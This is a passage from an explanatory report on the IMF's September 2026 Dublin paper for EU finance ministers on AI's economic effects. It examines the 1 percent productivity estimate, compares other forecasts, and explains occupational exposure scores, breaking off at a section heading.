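# The IMF's September 2026 Advice to EU Finance Ministers on AI and the Economy

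## What the IMF told EU finance ministers in Dublin

The finance ministers of the European Union met in Dublin on 18 and 19 September 2026 and discussed artificial intelligence (AI) on the second morning. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had written a discussion paper for them, *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), or the Dublin paper for short. In it, the IMF estimated that AI could raise European productivity by about 1 percent over five years. It also warned that incomes could grow more unequal, data centres could strain local power grids, and Europe could come to depend on AI from the United States and China. Much of the IMF's advice was already on the EU's agenda, above all completing the single market for goods, services, labour and capital, which national rules still divide.

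### The meeting and its powers

Ireland held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate EU law, in the second half of 2026. Simon Harris, Ireland's finance minister and Tánaiste (deputy prime minister), hosted the EU's finance ministers, and Gabriel Makhlouf of the Central Bank of Ireland hosted the EU's central bank governors (Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU, *Informal meeting of Economic and Financial Affairs ministers (ECOFIN)*, 2026).

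According to the official agenda, *Informal meeting of the EU Economy and Finance Ministers* (2026), ministers were to discuss the competitiveness of European banks over lunch on Friday. That afternoon they would hear Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, and Pablo Hernández de Cos, head of the Bank for International Settlements, on financial innovation. The AI session, "Future-proofing the Economy – the Impact of AI", was scheduled for Saturday from 09:30 to 12:30. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, was to open it with a presentation. Ministers would then split into groups by theme and finish with a discussion all together.

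To prepare, the ministers had the Dublin paper and an issues note by the Irish presidency. The notes for the working sessions came so late that the Dutch finance minister had to send them to parliament separately on 8 September (Heinen, 2026, *Nazending Presidency Issues Notes informele Ecofinraad 18 en 19 september 2026*).

ECOFIN is the usual name for the Council when economy and finance ministers sit in it. It adopts laws and issues recommendations to governments at its formal meetings, but not at informal ones. Ministers use informal meetings to exchange views on longer-term policy outside formal negotiations, according to CIJ Europe's report on an earlier one, *EU Finance Ministers Discuss Competitiveness and Geopolitical Risks in Copenhagen*. The Dutch government's briefing for its parliament, *Geannoteerde agenda Eurogroep en informele Ecofinraad 18 en 19 september 2026* (2026), lists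 the AI item as an exchange of views with no decision procedure. The ministers therefore could not have enacted anything that Saturday, even if they had all agreed with Georgieva. New EU law would need a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and then formal negotiation. National governments would decide on much of what the IMF recommended, such as changes to unemployment insurance.

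### Why the IMF was in the room

The IMF, an organisation of some 190 member countries, is best known for lending to governments that cannot make their foreign payments, but it also reviews the economic policies of all its members. It calls these reviews Article IV consultations, after the article of its founding treaty that provides for them. Because the euro countries share a currency and a central bank, the IMF also reviews the euro area as a whole.

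Georgieva had presented the conclusions of that year's euro area review to the Eurogroup, the euro countries' finance ministers, on 11 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Еврогрупа, 11 юни 2026 г* (2026), the Bulgarian-language page for the meeting. AI was not new to these ministers either, as the Council of the EU's *Economic and Financial Affairs Council* (2026) shows AI and cybersecurity in the financial sector on the Eurogroup's agenda for 9 July. The IMF's advice carries weight because of its research staff and access to ministers, but a government that is not borrowing from the Fund can ignore it.

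Weak growth made the subject urgent. The Dutch *Geannoteerde agenda* cites a Commission forecast of 0.9 percent growth for the euro area in 2026 and 1.2 percent in 2027. It also cites a finding by the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, that recent growth had come mainly from more people working and little from higher output per worker. Europe's population is ageing, so it cannot rely on adding workers for long.

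### Productivity, exposure and complementarity

*Labour productivity* is output per worker or per hour worked. It rises when people work better, and also when they get more equipment: a bakery that buys a second oven will sell more loaves per baker even if nobody has learned anything. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and it strips the oven out. Economists usually compute its growth as a remainder:

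growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

Suppose output and capital both grow by 3 percent and hours worked by 1.5 percent, and that capital earns a third of all income and labour two thirds. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for another. The remaining point is TFP growth, the part that more machines and more hours do not explain.

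The IMF's 1 percent figure refers to total factor productivity, according to a note under a chart in the Dublin paper, though the main text uses only the word "productivity". Any extra output per worker from buying more servers and software would therefore be on top of the 1 percent.

*AI exposure* is the degree to which an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. Exposure can help or harm workers. A judge and a filing clerk both work with documents all day and can both rank as highly exposed, but they differ in *complementarity*, the likelihood that AI helps the worker in an exposed job instead of taking it over. The IMF rates complementarity as high for judges and managers and low for clerical workers, who it believes face a greater risk of *displacement*, the loss of a job or of tasks because AI does the work.

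### The Dublin paper

The document is eleven pages long and lists no authors. It has an introduction, four short notes and fifteen references, all to the IMF's own work: working papers, staff notes, technical manuals, a country report, blog posts and one forthcoming study. Ministers were reading a digest of the Fund's research, which is normal for a background paper, but it means the references include no outside economists with higher or lower estimates.

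The IMF gives the 1 percent estimate in its introduction and says it depends on how fast firms and workers adopt AI. The estimate comes from country-by-country scenarios of future gains by Misch and colleagues at the Fund. The IMF adds that longer-run estimates are typically larger and highly uncertain. Countries differ in three ways. Some have better digital networks, more skilled workers and more innovative firms, which the IMF combines with regulation into an index of *AI preparedness*. Some have more of their workforce in the service industries that AI affects first. Some have chip factories, data centres or partners willing to share technology, while others have none of these. The same advance in AI could therefore affect Denmark and Bulgaria, for example, quite differently.

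**Labour.** In its first note, the IMF estimates that about 60 percent of workers in Europe's advanced economies are in occupations highly exposed to AI, and that AI is likely to complement the worker in about half of those jobs. Both figures are based on scores that Cazzaniga and colleagues at the IMF applied to occupations, so they describe the kinds of work people do rather than measure job losses. The IMF calls the net effect on employment uncertain.

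The IMF also presents an index of skill shortages. For each country, it takes the projected demand for new skills relative to the United States, subtracts the share of graduates with those skills, also relative to the United States, and scales the result from −1 to 1. A score above zero means that demand is projected to exceed supply. The index only compares each country with the United States, so it cannot show a shortage that both have.

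The IMF is cautious in its note about predicting who will suffer. University graduates should find it easier to use AI or to change jobs. Young people may adapt more easily than older workers, but AI is starting to take over the routine tasks that many people start their careers with. Women face both more risk and more opportunity because they more often work in occupations exposed to AI. In response, the IMF recommends retraining, lifelong learning, modernised unemployment insurance and easier movement of workers across borders.

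**Public sector.** The IMF describes possible uses of AI by governments, drawn from its technical manuals. Customs officers could use it to spot traders who misstate prices, tax officers to gather existing information on a company under audit, and budget offices to look for odd patterns in procurement. The note has no estimate of the extra tax revenue or savings, which makes this the least quantified part of the case for AI. The IMF wants governments to keep human judgment in the process, protect data and establish clear accountability.

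According to the same note, if AI does work that people used to do, more of the national income may go to the owners of capital and less to wages, which would reduce revenue for governments that rely on taxing wages. Tax rules may also encourage firms to replace workers with AI. Brollo and colleagues at the IMF compared the marginal effective tax rate on different assets, which is roughly the share of the return on one further investment that goes to tax. They used buildings as the benchmark, reasoning that buildings go together with workers, and found that some countries tax software, computers and intellectual property more lightly. But the chart that ministers saw shows only the ten economies with the largest bias, so it doesn't show how large the bias is in a typical EU country.

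**Energy.** Data centres already use around 3 percent of Europe's electricity, and the IMF expects a substantial increase. The size of the increase depends on how fast AI is adopted, how much of the computing takes place in Europe and how much energy efficiency improves. Most of the centres are around Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, so they strain the local grids there first. For this note the Fund had measurements of grid congestion and a model of electricity prices in 2030, both from the forthcoming study by D'Arcangelo and colleagues.

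The IMF recommends a more connected European power grid, joint planning of where data centres go, and lower taxes on electricity. Taxes and levies made up as much as 40 percent of the electricity price gap between the EU and the United States in recent years. But the IMF observes that operators increasingly choose sites near their customers and skilled staff, not necessarily where power is cheap. Steering them towards places with spare grid capacity means asking them to give up some of that proximity, and the note does not estimate what this would cost.

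**Geopolitics.** The last note covers the distribution of gains between countries, Europe's access to AI, and financial risks. In a simulation by Cerutti and colleagues, an optimistic scenario for total factor productivity raises world output by nearly 4 percent over ten years, and advanced economies may gain more than twice as much as low-income ones. The main developers of AI are outside Europe, and if Europeans lost access to leading foreign models, costs could rise sharply. The IMF gives no estimate for this and relies on an argument about incentives. No single firm has reason to pay for an expensive European alternative, although firms collectively might want one in a crisis. In finance, AI makes cyberattacks easier, and because banks share software, cloud services and payment networks, one weakness can spread widely. Algorithmic trading could also speed up market swings. On cyber risk,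 the IMF relies on a blog post by its own financial experts, Adrian and colleagues.

### What Reuters reported

Most people who heard about the paper did so through Reuters. Strupczewski (2026) filed the story, *IMF tells EU ministers AI could boost growth but increase economic strains*, from Dublin on the day of the session. Its figures are correct: 1 percent over five years, 60 percent of workers, and 3 percent of electricity. It also makes clear that the paper was a background note for an informal meeting.

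The story leaves out the public-sector note, one of the four, including the possible shift of income from wages to capital. It also leaves out the cyber and financial risks. A reader would think of AI as something that happens to governments, although a good part of the Dublin paper is about how governments can use it.

The larger discrepancy is about industrial policy. Strupczewski reported that the IMF thought Europe would need to invest significantly in its own AI industry to avoid relying on foreign technology. The Dublin paper's wording is weaker. After describing the risk of losing access to foreign models, the IMF wrote that adding targeted policies to broader reforms "could therefore be considered". It said governments should first weigh the costs and benefits, coordinate within the EU, aim any support at specific vulnerabilities and market failures, and avoid "stifling the innovative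 power of markets". Its examples are data centres, energy infrastructure and a wider choice of chip suppliers, and they don't include a European rival to the American and Chinese model developers.

The IMF's argument about incentives does point toward Reuters's reading. If European alternatives are collectively valuable but no firm will pay for them, someone else must, and governments are the obvious candidates. But the IMF stopped short of that conclusion. The difference between "could be considered" and "would need" matters a great deal to a minister deciding whether to spend public money.

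The story's last paragraph contains a smaller error. It says AI's gains will be uneven across the EU because more advanced economies are better prepared, but the simulation behind this claim compared advanced economies with low-income countries worldwide. The IMF did write that similar patterns were likely within Europe, but its note supported this with a chart of preparedness scores and gave no simulated gains for individual EU members. The reporter added the comparison with Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank who has criticised Europe's fragmented markets.

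### What ministers and officials said

The Dutch government set out its view before the meeting in its *Geannoteerde agenda*, the most informative statement by any participant. According to the agenda, studies of individual tasks and firms find significant productivity gains, but these do not yet show up in figures for the whole economy. Unemployment was not rising faster in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere. The Dutch nonetheless wanted to strengthen European AI capacity and infrastructure and to reduce risky dependence on foreign suppliers. This position was much more definite than the IMF's wording.

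The Dutch also worried about the AI investment boom itself, a danger missing from the Dublin paper. Companies increasingly borrow to invest in AI, and if the technology disappoints, the borrowers could be in trouble and share prices could fall. The IMF's note on finance instead covers the use of AI by attackers and traders.

Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU commissioner for economy and productivity, mostly warned about Europe falling behind. He said before the Dublin meeting that Europe had not "fully reaped" the productivity gains of the internet and must not repeat the mistake with AI, according to Agence Europe's *Valdis Dombrovskis warns that EU must “catch up” on artificial intelligence*. His message in Dublin seems to have been the same, judging by The Irish Times' *EU cannot fall behind US again in latest tech revolution, commissioner warns* (2026). In May, though, he had also admitted to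 concern about "the job losses the transition could cause", as Eunews (2026) reported, which is blunter than anything on employment in the Dublin paper.

Two days after the session, Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the OECD, also argued for speed in Euronews' *Europe cannot afford to miss AI transformation* (2026). He wrote that AI could raise productivity, wages and living standards, but only if Europe moved quickly to support its adoption. The headline referred to a "fiscal dividend within reach". The IMF had been more guarded, saying that AI's overall effect on public finances, among other things, remained highly uncertain.

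Georgieva's language grew stronger within weeks. At the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok on 12 October, the managing director called AI "a slow-moving tsunami" and warned that it could tilt the economy towards capital and away from labour, according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). The Dublin paper had already included the warning about capital and labour in the public-sector note that Reuters left out, but there it concerned what AI "may" do to tax bases.

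Heads of government then discussed AI at their own summit in Dublin in November, as Euronews reported in *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).

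## The calculation behind the 1 percent estimate

The 1 percent in the Dublin paper comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (2025), a working paper by Florian Misch, Ben Park, Carlo Pizzinelli and Galen Sher of the IMF. They estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 1.1 percent over five years, averaged over 31 countries: the 27 EU members, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In a later blog post, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025), they gave the same figure for the effect of AI adoption alone.

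Misch and colleagues calculated this gain, which nobody has observed, by multiplying three numbers. They took the method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had applied it to the United States.

### Three numbers multiplied

The method comes down to one line:

gain in TFP ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those tasks worth giving to AI × average cost saving

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, set out this approach; the paper had circulated since 2024. Misch and colleagues list the inputs. AI could perform 19.9 percent of the tasks in the US economy, counting each task by its share of the wage bill. For 23 percent of those tasks, the benefit of using AI would exceed the cost. In early trials with AI tools, the average saving in labour costs was 27 percent. Labour makes up only 53.5 percent of the cost of output, though, so the saving on total costs is smaller: 0.27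 × 0.535, or about 14.4 percent. Then:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years

Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB), quoted the same 0.66 percent in a speech, *AI and the euro area economy* (2026). Misch and colleagues used the 2024 version and quote 0.71 percent, slightly more than their rounded inputs give.

In this calculation, AI can do a fifth of the work in the economy, but Acemoglu excludes the tasks where using it wouldn't be profitable, which leaves less than 5 percent. That exclusion greatly lowers the estimate, because a 14 percent saving on so little of the economy is small overall.

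### Why cost shares are enough, and when they are not

It may seem odd that anyone can estimate an economy-wide effect without asking where the displaced workers go or what happens to prices. The justification is a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, now known as Hulten's theorem. Suppose a country spends €100 billion a year on producing everything it makes, and €5 billion of that goes on invoicing. AI then makes invoicing 10 percent cheaper. That frees €500 million worth of labour and equipment, which can produce about €500 million worth of something else. Output rises by 0.5 percent, which is invoicing's 5 percent share of costs times the 10 percent saving. With many activities, the gains add up:

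growth of TFP ≈ sum over all activities of (share of costs × proportional saving)

For small changes, the knock-on effects are small enough to ignore. Firms may send more invoices now that invoices cost less, and clerks will move to other jobs. But in a competitive economy, firms have already arranged their spending so that the last euro spent on any activity brings in about as much as the last euro spent on any other. Moving a few euros between activities therefore gains almost nothing extra.

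The formula works only for small changes. If AI cut the cost of invoicing by 90 percent, firms would reorganise around it, and the original 5 percent share would no longer be the right weight. New products are a worse problem, because a medicine that does not exist yet has no share of today's costs, so the formula gives its invention a weight of zero. The formula also leaves out faster research, because it measures a one-off rise in the level of productivity, while better research could make productivity grow faster year after year. Misch and colleagues say the model is unsuitable for estimating the effect of new industries or of faster scientific discovery.

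The theorem also requires markets that work well. This is a strong assumption in Europe, because the national barriers that the IMF wants removed can stop labour and capital from moving to their best use. If a former clerk in one country can't take a better job in another, the country loses part of the gain that the formula counts.

### What Misch and colleagues changed for Europe

Misch and colleagues first applied Acemoglu's own inputs to European data on industries, occupations and wages. The average gain was close to 0.8 percent, compared with about 0.7 percent for the United States. The gain was around 0.5 percent in Romania and close to 1 percent in Luxembourg. Europe's mix of industries therefore makes only a small difference to the average. They reached 1.1 percent only by changing the inputs.

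Misch and colleagues raised the first number, the share of tasks AI can do. Acemoglu had used task scores running from 0 to 1 and counted a task only if it scored 0.75 or more. They instead used the published scores of Eloundou and others, which give partial credit. Their appendix puts the relevant share of the economy at 6.8 percent, compared with 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's calculation. The 6.8 percent seems to be the share of work that AI can do and is worth giving to it, because multiplying it by a cost saving of about 16 percent gives 1.1 percent. That implies AI could do roughly 38 percent of tasks, nearly twice Acemoglu's share. They say they chose these scores because researchers cite them widely and a top journal published them. Those are reasons to trust the scoring method, but they don't show that a high score leads to a lower cost.

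They lowered the second number, from 23 to 18 percent, because European wages are lower. Software costs roughly as much in Sofia as in Zurich, but it saves a Swiss employer far more. To measure this, they compared the share of firms using AI in 2023 across 30 countries and 11 sectors. Each extra euro of hourly wage went with about 0.5 percentage points more firms using AI. US wages had averaged about 50 percent above European ones over the previous decade, a gap of €9.60 an hour, which translates into 5 points of adoption:

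23 − (0.52 × 9.6) ≈ 18 percent

This step is less certain than it looks because the European data count firms that use any AI at all, whereas the formula needs the share of tasks worth giving to AI. Misch and colleagues acknowledge that they assume wages affect both in the same way. The result also depends on the size of the wage gap. According to their footnote, average pay in 2022 was about €41,400 in Europe and €73,100 in the United States, a gap of 77 percent. With that gap, the same calculation would give European adoption of about 15 percent and a productivity gain of about 0.9 percent.

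The wage effect causes large differences within Europe. Misch and colleagues expect firms to find AI worthwhile for about 8 percent of suitable tasks in Bulgaria and 29 percent in Switzerland. In their preferred scenario, Luxembourg gains 2 percent over five years, more than four times as much as Romania. Most of the variation between countries comes from adoption, and most of the rest comes from the size of industries that use a lot of office work, such as finance. If the pattern is right, AI would make poorer members catch up with richer ones more slowly.

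Misch and colleagues also tested whether the cost of borrowing, the dominance of large firms, computer use, electricity prices or education explained AI adoption. None did so reliably. More educated workforces did use more AI, but the relationship disappeared after accounting for wages. This fits poorly with the Dublin paper's strong emphasis on digital infrastructure and skills. The 1 percent estimate does not use the IMF's preparedness index. Skills may still matter, because well-educated countries with good networks also pay high wages, and data from 2023 alone can't separate these causes well.

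Finally, Misch and colleagues spread the gain over five years instead of Acemoglu's ten. They argued that AI's abilities and adoption would not stay constant for a decade and that larger changes to the economy could begin after five years. But the multiplication does not determine how long the gain takes. Choosing five years instead of ten doubles the gain per year, and they concede that the gain could take longer.

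### The range of scenarios

The 1.1 percent estimate is one of 44 results that Misch and colleagues produced by combining eleven ways of scoring what AI can do with four assumptions about adoption. Norway's gain over five years ranges from almost nothing in the least favourable combinations to 5.1 percent in the most favourable. The middle half of the scenarios runs from 0.8 to 2.95 percent for Luxembourg and from about 0.3 to 0.7 percent for Romania.

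These ranges are not probabilities, because nobody has established that the 44 scenarios are equally likely, and many of them share the same weaknesses. Some of the spread also comes from how the data are reported. Luxembourg reports occupations only in very broad groups, so when a scoring method has a strict cut-off, whole groups fall below it at once and the country appears to have no work that AI could do. The Dublin paper showed ministers the range in a chart, but its text gave only the average.

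Misch and colleagues also give a much larger estimate outside the 44 scenarios. The 23 percent that Acemoglu used came from a study by Svanberg and others of when it would be profitable for a firm to build and run its own AI system. The study also considered specialist suppliers renting AI to many similar firms, which would share the cost. In that case, adoption in the United States would rise to around 80 percent of suitable tasks. Misch and colleagues estimate that the European equivalent would be 75 percent and that the productivity gain would be about four times as large, or roughly 4.5 percent over five years. They put this result in an appendix and a caveat, but it deserved more prominence given how firms buy AI now.

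### How much regulation could take away

The working paper also estimates that regulation could reduce the gain by more than 30 percent, from 1.1 percent to about 0.75 percent. The 1 percent figure that ministers saw does not include this reduction.

Misch and colleagues looked at three kinds of rules. Many countries require licences or training for certain occupations. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on high-risk uses of AI and on the developers of very large models. Data privacy laws especially affect finance, health, and information and communication. Misch and colleagues halved their estimate of AI's potential for every task, occupation or sector they judged these rules to affect. The privacy laws lower the productivity gain by 10 percent, and the AI Act and the occupational rules lower it by around 15 percent each. The combined loss is smaller than the sum of these three because some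 work falls under more than one set of rules.

Misch and colleagues assume that regulation removes half of AI's potential. They call this a reasonable balance between no effect and a complete block, and they describe the scenarios as hypothetical. Because the formula is a simple multiplication, the loss would have been roughly half as large if they had assumed a quarter instead. The exercise does measure how much of the economy the rules cover.

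The treatment of the AI Act looks especially rough. The Act adds duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Misch and colleagues assumed that these duties would discourage the use of AI for "hard" tasks, such as diagnosing a patient. But developers offer their most advanced models in Europe, and the duties apply to the developers, not to a hospital that uses the models. Rules on high-risk uses could affect a hospital much more directly.

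The more useful result is about occupational licensing, which rarely comes up in debates about AI. In this calculation, licensing lowers the estimated gains from AI as much as the AI Act does, and national governments could change much of it themselves. Misch and colleagues find licensing in about 32 percent of occupation categories in the Czech Republic and 7 percent in Bulgaria, though their count probably misses some. Countries license doctors and pilots for good reasons. The working paper doesn't estimate the benefits of any of these rules, so it can't show that relaxing them would be worthwhile.

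### Other forecasts in the same unit

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are hard to compare because economists publish them in different units. When Lane gave the ECB's estimates in March 2026, Reuters reported them under the headline *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026). That is about 0.4 percentage points a year, compared with about 0.2 in the IMF's estimate. The ECB's total is four times the IMF's 1 percent partly because it covers ten years instead of five.

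There is also the difference between total factor productivity and labour productivity. When TFP rises, investment becomes more profitable, so firms buy more equipment, and output per worker rises further. If capital eventually grows in line with output, the conversion is:

growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP ÷ labour's share of income

With labour earning two thirds of income, this means multiplying TFP growth by 1.5. The results of an OECD study, *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), are consistent with that. It estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth, a ratio of 1.5 to 1.6. At a ratio of 1.5, the IMF's 0.2 points of TFP growth would become about 0.3 points of labour productivity growth once investment had caught up.

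Filippucci and the others have since raised their range to between 0.3 and 0.9 points a year for TFP, according to a later abstract that the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) quotes in *奇跡か伝説か*. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) then extended the work to other large economies in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points a year of labour productivity growth where AI suits much of the work and adoption is widespread, as in the United States and the United Kingdom, and up to 50 percent less in several other G7 countries.

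Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the ECB, gave the newest European figures in a speech on 4 December 2026, published as *The AI opportunity for the euro area and the ECB* (ECB, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ECB's Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity* that he said fast and broad adoption could add 0.3 to 0.4 points a year to productivity over the next decade, and slower adoption about half that. Stanciuc doesn't specify the type of productivity, but Lane had given the same range for TFP in March.

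Lane also cited estimates by Antonin Bergeaud for the euro area, by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who adjusted Acemoglu's assumptions for the United States, and by the bank Goldman Sachs. The last column of the table converts every estimate to TFP.

| Estimate | Economy | As published | Measure | TFP, points per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.66% over ten years | TFP | 0.07 |
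| Misch and colleagues | 31 European countries | 1.1% over five years | TFP | 0.2 |
| ECB staff, slow adoption (Lane) | Euro area | about 0.2 points a year | TFP | 0.2 |
| Bergeaud | Euro area | 2.9% in total | TFP | 0.3 |
| ECB staff, fast adoption (Lane) | Euro area | 0.3–0.4 points a year | TFP | 0.3–0.4 |
| Aghion and Bunel | United States | 0.68 points a year (median) | TFP | 0.7 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | United States, United Kingdom | 0.4–1.3 points a year | Labour productivity | 0.3–0.9 |
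| Goldman Sachs | Widespread adoption | about 1.5 points a year | Labour productivity | 1.0 |

Expressed in the same unit, the European estimates are fairly close, between 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points a year. That would be a welcome but not transformative gain for an economy that the Commission expected to grow by 0.9 percent in 2026. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Misch and colleagues, Bergeaud, and the OECD economists all started from Acemoglu's framework, and the ECB's staff used the same ingredients. If the framework leaves out something important, all the estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

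The ECB's slow scenario assumes that 40 percent of employees use AI after ten years, which is already out of date as a count of users. The ECB's own survey found 40 percent in 2025, and Vujčić put the share at more than half by December 2026. The scenario could still prove realistic because many of those people use AI very little. Only 7 percent of euro area firms told the ECB that they used it significantly. The ECB's staff also assumed that AI makes exposed tasks 40 percent more productive and that such tasks account for 40 to 50 percent of the economy. Multiplying the slow scenario's inputs would give 6.4 percent over ten years, about three times its actual result. The staff must therefore scale the gain down somewhere, presumably because employees who use AI do so for only some of their suitable tasks.

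### How old the inputs are

All three numbers in the IMF's calculation describe AI from around 2023 or earlier. For Eloundou and others, a GPT model scored tasks by judging whether AI could cut the time they take by at least half. Misch and colleagues chose a version of the scores that allows for some software that did not yet exist, so it does not exactly describe AI in 2023. A more cautious version assumes that none of this additional software is developed, and a more optimistic one assumes that all of it is.

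The cost saving comes from early trials in which AI assisted a person. In the trials that Misch and colleagues list, people wrote short documents with ChatGPT 3.5, answered customers with a GPT-based tool or programmed with GitHub Copilot. By late 2026, models also work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The savings on such tasks could be much larger than 27 percent, although someone still has to specify the work and check it. Acemoglu cautions that savings could also be smaller, because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to judge. In one variant, the saving on hard tasks is only 7 percent.

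The profitability figure is the most outdated part of the calculation. Svanberg and others studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and the median system cost a firm between 2 and 3 million dollars, probably more than a bakery chain would spend to check its loaves. But most firms that use AI for text, code or analysis in 2026 pay a supplier by the month or by the amount of use instead of building their own systems. Their situation is closer to the rental scenario in Misch and colleagues' appendix, where adoption is 75 percent, than to the 18 percent scenario behind the headline figure.

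Because the formula multiplies its inputs, updating two of them changes the answer a great deal. Keep the 38 percent of tasks, raise adoption to 75 percent, and raise the labour saving from 27 to 40 percent, the productivity gain that the ECB's staff assumed. With labour at 60 percent of costs:

0.38 × 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.068, or nearly 7 percent

Over five years that would be about 1.4 points of TFP growth a year, above anything in the table. This is an illustration, not a forecast. Firms may not do everything the formula counts as "worth doing", and a cheap subscription doesn't cover the cost of reorganising a claims department, connecting old databases or retraining staff. Lane also points to the "productivity J-curve", the idea that firms first spend time and money adapting to a new technology, which lowers measured productivity before it rises. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a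 challenging global environment* reports that economists still had difficulty in 2026 finding clear signs of AI in economy-wide productivity statistics.

The 1 percent figure is probably too low as an estimate of what current AI could do for European productivity. It is more defensible as a forecast of what firms will achieve by 2031, mainly because they may be slow to adopt AI. In the calculation, however, adoption is low because AI is expensive relative to European wages.

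### The case for much faster growth

Some critics think that updating this calculation would not fix its main problem. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Acemoglu of claiming to cover AI's whole economic impact while leaving out the most important channels, especially research. According to the essay, greater use of computing in research and development could double the rate of productivity growth, even without more dramatic changes.

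A one-off gain of 1.1 percent is still 1.1 percent after thirty years, but the effect of faster growth compounds. If productivity growth doubled from 0.5 to 1 percent a year, output would be about 2.5 percent higher than otherwise after five years and about 16 percent higher after thirty. Lane took the possibility of faster growth seriously, saying that earlier technologies mostly made existing production cheaper, while AI could also speed up innovation. In the most optimistic scenarios Lane described, AI does the cognitive work, AI-powered robots do the physical work, and computing accounts for most of the value the economy produces.

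Forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The group gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These are judgements about capability, based mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. They matter for the IMF's figure because Misch and colleagues chose a five-year period partly on the assumption that AI's abilities would stay constant. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, that assumption will fail less than halfway through the period.

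The usual reply is that an economy can only move as fast as the work that AI can't do. Lane calls this the "weakest link" constraint. AI may design a drug in a day, but patients still have to take it for months before anyone knows whether it is safe. To see how strong the constraint is, suppose that AI makes a share *s* of all work free, and that the rest takes as much effort as before and remains just as necessary. Output can then grow to at most:

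1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its original level

If a fifth of all work becomes free, output rises by 25 percent and then levels off. Output doubles if half of all work becomes free, and rises tenfold if 90 percent does.

Hard-to-automate work therefore limits how much AI can raise output, but the limit is not necessarily low. The 38 percent of tasks in Misch and colleagues' preferred scenario account for about 23 percent of total costs. If AI did all of them at no cost, output could rise by about 30 percent. Misch and colleagues get 1.1 percent from the same tasks because they assume that firms use AI for only a fraction of them and save only part of the cost. The weakest-link argument thus explains little of the IMF's low five-year estimate.

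Slow adoption and regulation are stronger replies to the critics over that period. Even if an AI system outperformed every expert in 2028, firms would still have to buy it, licensing boards would have to accept its work, and builders would have to put up factories for its inventions. The critics can answer that a sufficiently capable system would also help with adoption, by connecting the old databases and redesigning the claims department. But it could not as easily shorten a clinical trial or change a licensing law. A finance ministry planning its budget to 2031 could reasonably use something near the IMF's figure as a cautious baseline, but it would be unwise to treat the 44 scenarios as the full range of what might happen, because they all leave out faster research.

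## How jobs are scored for exposure to AI

The IMF's growth estimate starts with the tasks that AI can do, but its figures on jobs come from an older set of scores, which rank occupations by how much they depend on abilities that AI also has. The Dublin paper's shares of highly exposed jobs come from this ranking: 60 percent in advanced Europe, 45 percent in emerging Europe and 40 percent worldwide. "Highly exposed" means only that an occupation is in the upper half of the ranking.

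*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) applied the scores to employment data from 142 countries. Its measure of complementarity comes from *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023).

### Ranking occupations

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the exposure scores in 2021. They listed ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. People recruited online rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension scored 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. An ability's exposure to AI is the sum of its ten ratings.

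To move from abilities to jobs, Felten and the others used O*NET, a US government database of nearly 1,000 occupations. It contains ratings of how common and how important each ability is in each occupation. An occupation's score is a weighted average:

exposure of an occupation = sum of (exposure of each ability × prevalence × importance) ÷ sum of (prevalence × importance)

Judges and clerks score high, and dishwashers score low. The score has no natural unit, so 0.7 doesn't mean AI can do 70 percent of a job.

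Cazzaniga and colleagues count an occupation as highly exposed if it scores above the median, so half of all occupations are highly exposed by definition. If every occupation employed the same number of people, the share of workers in highly exposed occupations would be 50 percent in every country. The actual share is higher in advanced economies, at 60 percent, because they have more managers, professionals and clerks. It is lower worldwide because so many people farm or do manual work. Because the cutoff is relative, the share in advanced economies would still be 60 percent if AI became twice as good at everything.

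The share of workers counted as highly exposed depends heavily on the cutoff. Almost 70 percent of UK workers have jobs in the upper half of the exposure ranking, but only 40 percent have jobs in the top fifth. In the United States, the share falls from about 60 percent to almost 30 percent. Neither cutoff is uniquely correct, and Cazzaniga and colleagues used the top 30 percent in another part of their note to make their results comparable with earlier waves of automation.

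Pizzinelli and colleagues warned that the exposure measure was "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the absolute number of exposed workers. Three months later, all five were among the eight economists who published the 60 percent figure. The eight explained that the scores are relative, but the Dublin paper's note on labour leaves this out.

### Scoring a judge and a clerk

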